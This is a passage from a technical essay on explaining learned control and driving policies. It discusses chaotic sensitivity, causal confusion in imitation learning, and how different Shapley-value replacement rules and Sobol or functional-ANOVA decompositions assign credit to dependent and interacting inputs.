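The effect of a small change on a later state is the product of the sensitivities of all the steps in between. Both cars have a sensitivity of 0.5 per step, so small changes shrink toward zero. With a sensitivity of 1.1, a change would grow nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. When the state has several components, each sensitivity is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, but the effect is still their product.

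*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured this growth for learned policies using the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average growth per step of the logarithm of a tiny change. Neighbouring trajectories converge when the exponent is negative and separate exponentially when it is positive. The paper tested policies trained with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks. On the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents and the Dreamer policies had slightly positive ones. On all the walking and running tasks, every algorithm produced positive exponents.

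For Dreamer on the walking task, the exponent was 0.161, so a tiny change doubles about every four steps. In a walking run with SAC, tilting the robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start produced clearly different movements after 50 steps. A closed-loop attribution of a leg's exact position at step 100 would therefore assign a large influence to almost any input, even trivial ones. Analysts can avoid this by explaining a shorter stretch of the run, or an average over many runs. Explaining a single run's total reward instead doesn't solve the problem, because the rewards were also chaotic on the harder tasks.

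Young and Pugeault attribute this to the policies, since the exponent was zero when the robots took no actions. That comparison is weak evidence, because a walking robot that takes no actions presumably falls over and lies still. Better evidence comes from a version of Dreamer that they trained to keep its predicted futures close together. This training lowered the exponent for standing upright from 0.169 to 0.065, while the reward fell only from 973 to 962. Policies that perform about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they amplify small changes.

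Gradients also become unreliable over long runs. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, differentiated through simulations of a walking robot called Ant. The outcome was a smooth function of the policy's parameters after a few steps but an extremely jagged one after many. The variance of the gradients across random seeds grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging helps slowly, since halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. Metz and colleagues found that making random changes of a finite size and measuring the outcomes can work better than using derivatives, although this becomes inefficient with many inputs. They studied gradients for training, but a gradient with respect to an early observation involves the same product of Jacobians.

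Contact between objects can make gradients wrong without making them look unreliable. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a function that jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot's hand touches a cup if its position plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. In any single run, a tiny shift of the hand almost never changes whether it touches the cup, so the gradient is zero. The average gradient over many runs is then zero with no variance, even though shifting the hand changes the probability of contact.

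Many simulators replace the jump with a steep slope, which makes the gradient correct in theory. But nearly all runs still have a gradient of zero, and a few have an enormous one. If one run in 1,000 has a gradient of 1,000 and the rest have zero, the true average is 1, but an analyst who takes 100 runs would see only zeros about 90 per cent of the time. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that controlling variance often matters more in practical robot training than detecting such jumps. The jumps remain a serious concern for attribution, because whether the hand touched the cup is often what needs explaining.

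Sobol indices do not need gradients, but long runs can make first-order indices uninformative. Suppose a car's offset starts at 1, and at each step the grip multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability and independently of the other steps. After one step, the grip explains all the variance in the offset. After ten steps, the first-order indices of the ten grip values add up to only 30 per cent, and after twenty steps to 6 per cent. The rest of the variance comes from interactions, because the effect of each multiplication depends on the others. At twenty steps, each grip value has a first-order index of 0.3 per cent but a total index of 20 per cent. This does not happen in every long run. The sensor errors in the earlier example never interact, because the total steering is a weighted sum of them.

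### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, an input can be useful for predicting an expert's recorded actions but harmful when the agent acts for itself. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian is in the road. Its error on the recordings is low because the light and the braking nearly always occur together.

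Open-loop attribution on the human's recordings would detect this, since erasing the light would remove the braking. Closed-loop attribution could miss it. If the network starts driving with the light off, it never brakes, so the light never comes on and erasing it changes nothing. The light would get zero attribution even though the network's reliance on it caused the drive to end in a collision. A sensor error that made the light appear to be on for a single frame would reveal the problem, because the network would brake, which would turn on the real light and keep the network braking.

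To test for causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues added the agent's previous action to its observations in several games and control tasks. The policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed altogether. The same pattern appears in results they cite for networks that drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with or without information about the car's past path:

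| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the network without history.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of the inputs. They then run it with different subsets and fit a linear model to the returns. The linear model's weights are a kind of closed-loop attribution, since they estimate how much each input helps when the environment responds. However, they apply to a network trained with missing inputs, not to an ordinary policy.

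The problem persists in current systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it an ongoing hazard of imitation learning and lists several forms. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action (*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, 2020). Some researchers blame feedback rather than causal confusion, because feedback takes the agent into situations that its training data does not cover. Either way, accurate predictions on recorded data do not show that an input helps the agent act.

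In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues try to prevent the confusion during training. A vision-language model picks out the objects that matter for the task, and the training procedure penalises the policy network for activity elsewhere in the image. In half of their driving experiments, they added icons for the previous braking, steering and throttle to the images. The table shows driving scores from closed-loop simulation (higher is better).

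| | Plain imitation | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Training routes, no icons | 47.83 | 62.36 |
| Training routes, icons | 32.77 | 44.73 |
| New routes, no icons | 12.20 | 30.17 |
| New routes, icons | 8.83 | 26.76 |

AutoFocus-IL drives better than plain imitation in every condition, but the icons still affect it. On the training routes they lower its score by 17.6 points, compared with 15.1 for plain imitation, and on the new routes they lower both methods' scores by about 3.4 points. The method seems to improve driving in general more than it removes this particular confusion.

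The results for a real robot arm are more convincing. Plain imitation lifted a carrot in five of ten attempts without distracting objects in the background and in one of ten with them, while AutoFocus-IL succeeded in seven of ten in both conditions. In a second task, pulling a pot, the distractors reduced successes from two to zero for plain imitation and from eight to six for AutoFocus-IL. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample. Gong and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each condition, so the results measure how much misleading inputs reduce success, not how much a given policy uses them.

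### Planning from the car's own motion

Driving planners provide a second case. Researchers often test them on nuScenes by comparing each plan with the path that a human driver took over the next three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a small network that receives no images, only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 metres. VAD and UniAD, two well-known camera-based planners that also receive motion data, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres. Without that data, their errors rose to 1.25 and 1.03 metres.

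When Li and colleagues blanked all of VAD's cameras, its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, but when they halved the speed it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. They concluded that VAD's plans depend mainly on the car's motion. One reason is that 73.9 per cent of the dataset is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right.

The comparison overstates the contrast somewhat. A halved speed is false information, whereas a blank image only withholds information, and a plan that starts at half the true speed will naturally fall metres behind the human. Blank cameras also harmed the plans more by other measures, raising the share that hit another road user from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and the share that hit the kerb from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent.

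The open-loop test also makes the car's motion unusually informative. Each plan starts from the speed and acceleration that the human driver chose, so a car that is already slowing down for a junction partly reveals what the human will do next. In a closed loop, the speed results from the planner's own earlier decisions, so it doesn't reveal the human's next action in this way.

Later closed-loop tests confirmed that motion data is not enough. *ReAL-AD* (2025) tested AD-MLP, a similar network that also receives the car's past path, on the simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. AD-MLP got a driving score of 17.91 and a success rate of zero. It also did badly in Bench2Drive's open-loop test, where its average error was more than 3 metres, compared with 0.84 metres for the camera-based planner that *ReAL-AD* proposes. The problem was therefore partly the easy roads in nuScenes, as well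 as the missing feedback.

Wang and colleagues compared published open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between open-loop path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should mean better driving, but this one is far from statistically significant, and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. An open-loop score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight planners. It still ranked SafeDrive, a cautious planner, third, while SafeDrive came fifth in the closed loop, where driving too slowly incurs penalties. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends treating such scores as a proxy and adding at least one closed-loop test.

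### The same change in both kinds of test

These correlations compare planners rather than the inputs that attribution compares. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, come closer by degrading the camera images given to one model, Impromptu-VLA, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The model also receives the car's motion over the previous three seconds as text. The open-loop test measures path error on nuScenes, and the closed-loop test scores safety in simulated near-accidents.

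| | Change in path error | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| No image | +7.1% | −14.6% |
| Image downsampled by 90% | +2.6% | −31.5% |
| Blocks of the image shuffled | +4.5% | +8.0% |

The ranking depends on the test. Removing the image does the most harm in the open loop, while a very coarse image does the most harm in the closed loop. Shuffling blocks of the image improves the safety score, perhaps because the model drives more cautiously, as He and colleagues suggest. But the two tests use different scenes and measures, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The unaltered model also collides in 76.6 per cent of the simulated scenarios, and He and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

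In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. They first removed one input at a time in an open loop. In a sample of unusual traffic situations, removing the car's recent motion had about 12 times as much effect as blanking the cameras on how far ahead the model planned to drive. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement.

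They then tested in a closed loop whether the model would respond to an obstacle as it came closer. They placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 simulated scenes, instead of altering the model's inputs directly. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Rerunning the unaltered scenes produced no comparable change, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

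In a stricter test, a car already in the scene either drove on or stopped. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the stopped car in 13. Feedback did not correct this weak braking the way it corrected the errors of the lane-keeping controller, which steers harder the further it is from the centre. Alpamayo's plans mainly follow the recent speed of the car it drives, and in a closed loop that speed results from its earlier plans, so braking too gently at one moment can lead to braking too gently at the next.

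## What should replace an input that is removed

A network needs a value in every input slot, so an engineer who wants to know how a driving policy would steer without its speed reading has to supply some other speed. The distribution that supplies such values is called the reference distribution, and changing it can move all the credit for an action from one input to another.

Analysts mainly use four replacement rules. Let f be the policy's output, x_S the present values of the known inputs and X_R the missing inputs. The set function is then one of the following:

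Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b)

Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Causal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

A fixed baseline b is a value the analyst picks, such as a speed of zero. Blurring part of an image is a related choice. Marginal replacement takes the missing values from randomly chosen moments of recorded driving, regardless of the known inputs. Conditional replacement takes them only from moments when the known inputs had their present values. Causal replacement uses the values the missing inputs would take if someone set the known inputs to their present values. Judea Pearl's "do" notation marks a variable as set rather than observed.

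Shapley's axioms do not determine which rule to use for replacing a removed input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the axioms give only one way to divide a given set function, but each replacement rule produces a different set function.

The simplest rule is to replace a removed input with a fixed baseline, but the baseline is rarely neutral. For a driving policy, a speed of zero means that the car has stopped. Beechey and colleagues reject placeholder values because an agent that never encountered them in training has not learned to treat them as missing information. They also reject training a new policy for each subset of inputs, because the new policy might never converge or might behave quite differently from the one being explained.

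### Speeds that never occur in a bend

The choice of replacement matters a great deal for agents because their own behaviour makes their inputs depend on one another. For example, a car that brakes before bends is slow in bends and fast on straights, and its speed also depends on its previous commands.

Suppose a driving policy has two inputs, the bend of the road and the speed. Half of a recorded drive is straight road at 100 km/h, where the policy steers at 0 degrees, and half is hairpin bends at 30 km/h, where it steers at 20 degrees. Marginal replacement also queries the policy in a hairpin at 100 km/h and on a straight at 30 km/h, although neither occurs in the drive. The table shows how much credit each input gets for the difference between the 20-degree command in a hairpin and the average command of 10 degrees, for three policies that steer identically on this drive.

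| Policy | Output in hairpin at 100 km/h | Output on straight at 30 km/h | Marginal credit (bend, speed) | Conditional credit (bend, speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers by the bend | 20 | 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Steers by the speed | 0 | 20 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Erratic in unfamiliar states | −40 | 0 | −5, 15 | 5, 5 |

Conditional replacement cannot distinguish the policy that steers by the bend from the one that steers by the speed, although the speed-based policy would leave a straight road as soon as it met slow traffic. Marginal replacement distinguishes them, but it also gives the erratic policy's bend input negative credit, only because of what that policy outputs in a situation the car never meets.

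The same limitation affects the road-sign example, in which direction and distance always change together. Conditional replacement gives them equal credit even if the network uses only the direction.

### Credit for an unused input

Inputs are usually less strongly related than this. Suppose an action equals one input, x₁, and does not depend on another, x₂. Both inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.8, and both currently equal 1. If only x₂ is known, the best guess for x₁ is 0.8x₂, or 0.8.

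| Replacement | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ or both share a cause | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, x₂ gets ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4. The causal credits depend on why the inputs are correlated. If x₁ is the car's speed and x₂ is the previous throttle command, then x₂ causes x₁ and gets 0.4. If the inputs are two cameras' measurements of the same bend, changing one would not change the other, so x₂, which the agent does not use, gets 0.

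The conditional shares are different for explained variance. x₂ alone explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the action's variance, so the Shapley shares are ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.64) = 0.68 for x₁ and 0.32 for x₂.

### The case for independent draws

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that x₂ should get no credit, because changing it never changes the output. The paper distinguishes real-world features from the numbers a program receives. Pressing the throttle changes a real car's speed, but an analyst can overwrite the throttle entry in the program's input and leave the speed entry alone. Only these entries cause the output. To find the effect of setting some of them, the analyst therefore draws the others from their usual joint distribution, which is marginal replacement. This requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the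 world.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They compared both rules on linear functions, where they defined an input's correct credit as its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. Marginal replacement came much closer to this standard. But the marginal Shapley value of a linear function is that same product, so by choosing this standard they had already assumed that marginal replacement was correct.

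Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, and the fitted model used only three. Conditional replacement still gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such credit that a model uses an attribute it is supposed to ignore.

They also found a practical problem that is serious for continuous observations. If every recorded value is unique, only the moment being explained matches any known input. Knowing any single input then appears to determine the action completely, so all inputs get equal credit, whatever the policy does. One can treat nearby values as equal, but the credits in the diabetes model changed with how close values had to be to count as equal.

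### The case for consistent draws

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal replacement evaluates a model on kinds of input it was never trained on, where it may behave wildly, as the erratic policy does at 100 km/h in a hairpin. Beechey and colleagues apply the objection to agents, arguing that one cannot interpret the change in a policy's behaviour if the combination of inputs corresponds to no valid state.

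Frye and colleagues tested the rules on artificial data with 20 features that normally agree. In one per cent of cases, the first five features took the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. With marginal replacement, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do so at very low noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Far fewer failed with conditional replacement.

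This is good evidence that drawing replacement features independently can ruin an explanation, but not that the model misbehaved. Features mixed from different cases no longer agree with each other, so many of the mixtures really were outliers, and the model was right to flag them. The explanation failed because it compared one outlier with others. Independent draws would cause the same problem for a policy trained to detect sensor faults.

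In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Marginal replacement gave sex a credit of zero in the new network, while conditional replacement gave similar credits for both networks. An auditor who relies on marginal credits could therefore clear a model that reconstructs sex from other inputs.

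Conditional credits describe the data as well as the model. Frye and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts drug use from ten yes-or-no answers. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional credits. For a driving policy, conditional credits show which inputs carry information about the command, and which inputs do so depends on where and how the car drove.

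Beechey and colleagues respond to the problem of unused inputs getting credit by arguing that such inputs are rare, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. But a barely used input can also get a large credit. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) consider the output x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and x₂ is independent of both. Shapley values attribute 20 per cent of the explained variance to x₃.

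Conditional replacement is also harder to carry out. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that analysts usually don't know the conditional distribution and must approximate it. Frye and colleagues trained either a generative model to supply the missing values or a network to predict the set function directly. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) uses only observed data points. This suits recorded drives but requires enough similar moments.

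*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) compromises by multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that implausible combinations of input values have little effect. The credits then add up to a difference between weighted outputs, which for a steering policy is no longer in degrees.

### Causes among the inputs

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) introduces causal replacement. In one example, a model receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Marginal replacement gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter. Causal replacement gives different explanations for the two days because it also credits the season for its indirect effect through the temperature.

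Heskes and colleagues also criticise conditional replacement because it assigns the same credit regardless of which input causes the other. If the model used only the season, conditional replacement would also credit the temperature, even though heating the air does not change the season.

When x₂ causes x₁, the Shapley average can also be restricted to orderings in which causes come before their effects. This raises the credit for x₂ from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the credit for x₁ from 0.6 to 0.2. These asymmetric values emphasize the root cause, but adding a causal link of zero strength can change them. Heskes and colleagues show this for a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is on. When the output is 1, each input normally gets ¼. Merely stating that one input comes first changes its credit to 0 and the other's to ½.

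Causal relations among inputs are easier to work out for agents, because earlier actions can cause later observations but not the reverse. A driving simulator also contains a causal model of the car and its surroundings, so an engineer can set the speed and see which other inputs change.

### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared two of the rules on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. Its policy, trained in simulation, received eight inputs: the angles of three joints, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The policy returned a movement for each joint and a signal to open or close the gripper.

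For the causal version, Remman and colleagues assumed that causes run in this order:

target angle → joint angles → gripper opening and distances → lever angle

The paper acknowledges two flaws in its ordering of the inputs. The target angle does not affect any other input, but the software required it to have a place in the order. The software also could not represent joints that affect the distances but not the gripper.

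They explained three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. Causal replacement generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while marginal replacement gave more to the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up over half the total size of the marginal credits for three of the four actions. The target angle received about the same credit under both rules, which suggests its artificial place in the order did little harm.

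This is the x₁ and x₂ example on a real machine. The joint angles determine the hand's position, and so its distance from the lever. Causal replacement therefore credits the joint angles with the distances' effect on the policy. Remman and colleagues find this more intuitive, since the policy controls the joints and needs their positions to do so. But the assumed causal order already made this shift of credit to the joints likely, and they did not test either explanation by changing an input on the robot or asking users.

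The grasp shows how much the results of causal replacement depend on the causal graph. During the grasp, the method gave the lever's angle the least credit of all inputs, although the policy can hardly make the arm grasp a lever without information about where it is. Remman and colleagues suspect that some of the angle's credit went to inputs earlier in the causal order. That order is itself doubtful here, because one fixed order cannot describe both phases of the task. Before the grasp, the lever's angle helps determine where the policy moves the arm, and the arm has not yet moved the lever. During the pull, the arm does move the lever.

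### Matching the rule to the question

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both marginal and conditional replacement introduce serious problems. Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is explicit. For the speed input of a driving policy, the rules answer these questions:

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | How would the command change if the speed entry switched to this particular value? |
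| Marginal | How would the command change, on average, if the speed entry came from an unrelated moment? |
| Conditional | How much does the speed help someone predict the command during the policy's normal driving? |
| Causal | How would the command change if someone set the car's speed and everything that depends on it followed? |

An engineer worried about a faulty speedometer needs marginal replacement, because a fault could produce the unusual combinations of inputs that it creates. Marginal replacement is also better for finding causal confusion, as in the dashboard-light example of de Haan and colleagues, because conditional replacement would assign importance to the light even if the network did not use it. Conditional replacement suits an engineer who wants to know which sensors carry the information behind the policy's decisions.

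*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper with Shapley attributions state which version it computes. For an agent, the paper should also state which policy collected the data, since a more cautious driver would produce data with a different relationship between speed and bends.

### When variances no longer add up

Sobol indices face a similar problem, because the variances of the effects behind them add up only when the inputs are independent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work out what happens to a weighted sum of two correlated Gaussian inputs. For the action x₁, with a correlation of 0.8, the usual formulas give

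f₁ = x₁

f₂ = 0.8x₂

f₁₂ = −0.8x₂.

These parts still add up to the action, but their variances (1, 0.64 and 0.64) add up to 2.28 instead of 1. The formulas also produce an "interaction" in a policy that just copies one input, and this term only cancels the effect assigned to x₂.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
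| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total index of x₁ is now smaller than its first-order index, which cannot happen with independent inputs. Alone, x₁ explains all the variance, but once x₂ is known, only 36 per cent of the variance is left for x₁ to explain. A total index of zero also no longer shows that a policy ignores an input. In an example from Cho and Joseph, the output is x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are perfectly correlated. Both total indices are zero because either input makes the other redundant.

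Estimating the indices by swapping columns also fails, because a swap can produce an impossible combination of inputs. Owen and Prieur mention a distribution with only three possible points, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), where a swap can produce (1,1).

Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects, which are Shapley values computed on explained variance. The value of a set S of inputs is Var(E[Y | X_S]), the variance in the output Y that those inputs explain. Knowing another input never lowers this value, so no input gets a negative share, and the shares always add up to the total variance of Y. The method works for any dependence between inputs, even when some combinations of input values are impossible.

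However, Shapley effects give credit to unused inputs, and redundant inputs reduce every input's share. If a policy uses one speed sensor and an engineer adds nine perfect copies that the policy does not use, each of the ten sensors gets a tenth of the credit that the original had.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) changes the division so that an unused input gets zero, as long as it is not perfectly correlated with the used inputs. The method starts from total indices and gives more weight to orderings in which the successive sets of inputs have small total indices, instead of weighting all orderings equally. In Cho and Joseph's example with a coefficient of 0.001, the share of x₃ falls from 20 per cent to 0.00005 per cent. But if x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, the method gives each half, because it is impossible to tell from the data which one the policy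 uses.

Cho and Joseph extend the method to noisy data. They first select the inputs that improve predictions of the output and then divide the variance among only those inputs. This also saves computation, since selecting 10 of 30 inputs reduces the number of subsets from about a billion to 1,024.

### Generalised functional ANOVA

Another repair keeps the split into effects but no longer requires all of them to be uncorrelated. Such decompositions are called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). In the generalised version, each effect must be uncorrelated only with functions of a smaller subset of its own inputs. For example, the interaction of x₁ and x₂ must be uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but the separate effects of x₁ and x₂ may be correlated with each other.

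For the action x₁, this gives f₁ = x₁ and sets the other effects to zero. The unused input gets no credit, as with marginal replacement, but the decomposition depends only on states that occur.

The variances of the effects still don't sum to the action's variance unless covariances are included, and these can make an input's share negative. Suppose the action is x₁ − 0.5x₂, with the same correlation of 0.8. The two effects have variances of 1 and 0.25, and their covariance contributes −0.8, so the action's variance is 0.45. If each input gets half of the covariance term, x₁ has a share of 133 per cent and x₂ a share of −33 per cent. Owen and Prieur object that an unused input, with a share of zero, would then rank above x₂.

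*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit formula for these effects when inputs are continuous and dependent. For each set of inputs, Ferrere and colleagues build terms by multiplying polynomials that each average to zero over their input's range, then dividing the product by the probability density of that set. The density cancels when one computes the correlation between a term and a function of only some of those inputs. One can then average at least one polynomial separately, which gives zero, so the correlation is zero. They prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one stable expansion in these terms. An analyst can estimate the coefficients by fitting the expansion to the policy's outputs.

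The proof assumes that inputs lie in a bounded range and that their joint density is above some positive minimum everywhere in it, which means every combination of inputs in that range must be possible. A policy that never takes a hairpin at 100 km/h violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover many of the agents for which dependence between inputs matters most.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows impossible combinations of inputs, provided each input has a limited number of categories. The method found an almost exact decomposition for a mushroom classifier in 0.3 seconds, using only the separate effects of its 22 inputs. Other models were harder, such as a classifier of poker hands, for which separate effects explained only 0.3 per cent of the variance, presumably because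 the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine.

When some combinations never occur, the decomposition is no longer unique. If two yes-or-no inputs are always equal, one can attribute the output entirely to either of them. The algorithm goes through effects in a fixed order, simplest first, and skips any that earlier ones already express. In one test, the third input was always equal to the second, and the function used both, but the decomposition left out the third. Listing the inputs in the opposite order would have left out the second instead. In the hairpin example, the algorithm would attribute the steering entirely to the bend or entirely to the speed, depending on which the engineer listed first.

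## How effects that inputs have only together should be reported

The third action of the toy policy, a₃ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂, depends on x₁ only through its product with x₂. Sensitivity analysts report such a joint effect as a separate term, while Shapley methods divide it equally between the inputs. Saliency methods that alter one input at a time never measure it separately and can miss it. The table shows three ways to report the action's variance.

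| | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order indices and interaction | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total indices | 0.8 | 1 | – | 1.8 |
| Shapley effects | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 1 |

An engineer who saw only the first-order indices might disconnect the sensor for x₁, although flipping x₁ changes the third action by 4. The total indices would prevent this mistake, but they don't show that x₁ is useless without x₂. Measuring x₁ removes none of the variance if x₂ is unknown and 80 per cent if x₂ is known. The Shapley effect of x₁ is the average of the two, so the engineer might wrongly expect from it that measuring x₁ would remove 40 per cent.

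Song, Nelson and Staum note in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* that analysts often report first-order and total indices together because neither handles interactions adequately. Splitting interactions equally, as Shapley effects do, is a convention. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) also offer a version in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* that averages only over causal orderings, like the asymmetric values described earlier. If x₁ had to come first, it would get 0 and x₂ would get 1, because the whole interaction goes to the input that completes it.

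### Why Shapley effects lie between the Sobol indices

Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, shows that if the inputs are independent, each Shapley effect lies between the input's first-order and total indices. Let σ²ᵤ be the variance of the effect that involves exactly the inputs in a set u. A set of known inputs explains variance equal to the sum of σ²ᵤ over all its subsets u.

Consider one of these effects by itself. Knowing some of its inputs explains none of its variance, and knowing all of them explains all of it. The inputs in u are therefore interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets σ²ᵤ divided by |u|, the number of inputs in u. By nullity, all other inputs get nothing. Linearity then allows the shares from different effects to be added up, so the Shapley effect of input i, as a share of the total variance, is

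Shᵢ = Σ (σ²ᵤ / |u|) / Var(Y),

where the sum runs over all sets u that contain i. The first-order index includes only the effect of i alone, and the total index counts every effect in the sum at full weight. The Shapley effect gives each interaction a weight between zero and one, so

Sᵢ ≤ Shᵢ ≤ Tᵢ.

Since an interaction has at least two inputs, its weight in the Shapley effect is at most one half. The Shapley effect is therefore never above the midpoint of the two Sobol indices, and it equals the midpoint when all interactions are between pairs. For x₁, the Shapley effect is 0.4, halfway between the Sobol indices of 0 and 0.8.

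When inputs are dependent, an input's first-order index can be larger than its total index, as it was for the action that copied x₁ while x₂ was correlated with x₁. According to *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), the Shapley effect still lies between these two indices in a linear model with two Gaussian inputs, whichever is larger.

### An index for each pair

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair of inputs its own number. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states the definition that Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999:

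φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(S)

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The sum runs over all subsets S that contain neither i nor j. Δᵢⱼ(S) measures how much more the two inputs contribute jointly than separately when the inputs in S are already known. The weights add up to one, so the index is a weighted average of these differences.

Owen's example of the Shapley value also illustrates this index. Three people, A, B and C, can each earn 4 million francs alone. A and B together earn 9 million, A and C earn 10 million, B and C earn 11 million, and all three earn 15 million. Their Shapley values are 4.5, 5 and 5.5 million. Without C, A and B earn 9 − 4 − 4 = 1 million more together than separately. With C on the team, the difference is 15 − 10 − 11 + 4 = −2 million. The interaction index of A and B is the average of these two differences, −0.5 million.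 The average alone doesn't show that their interaction is positive without C and negative with C.

In *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, Rabitti and Borgonovo apply the same idea to explained variance. For the third action of the toy policy, their Shapley–Owen index is 1 − 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. When the inputs are independent, the index is never negative, because it is a weighted sum of the variances of all effects that involve both inputs.

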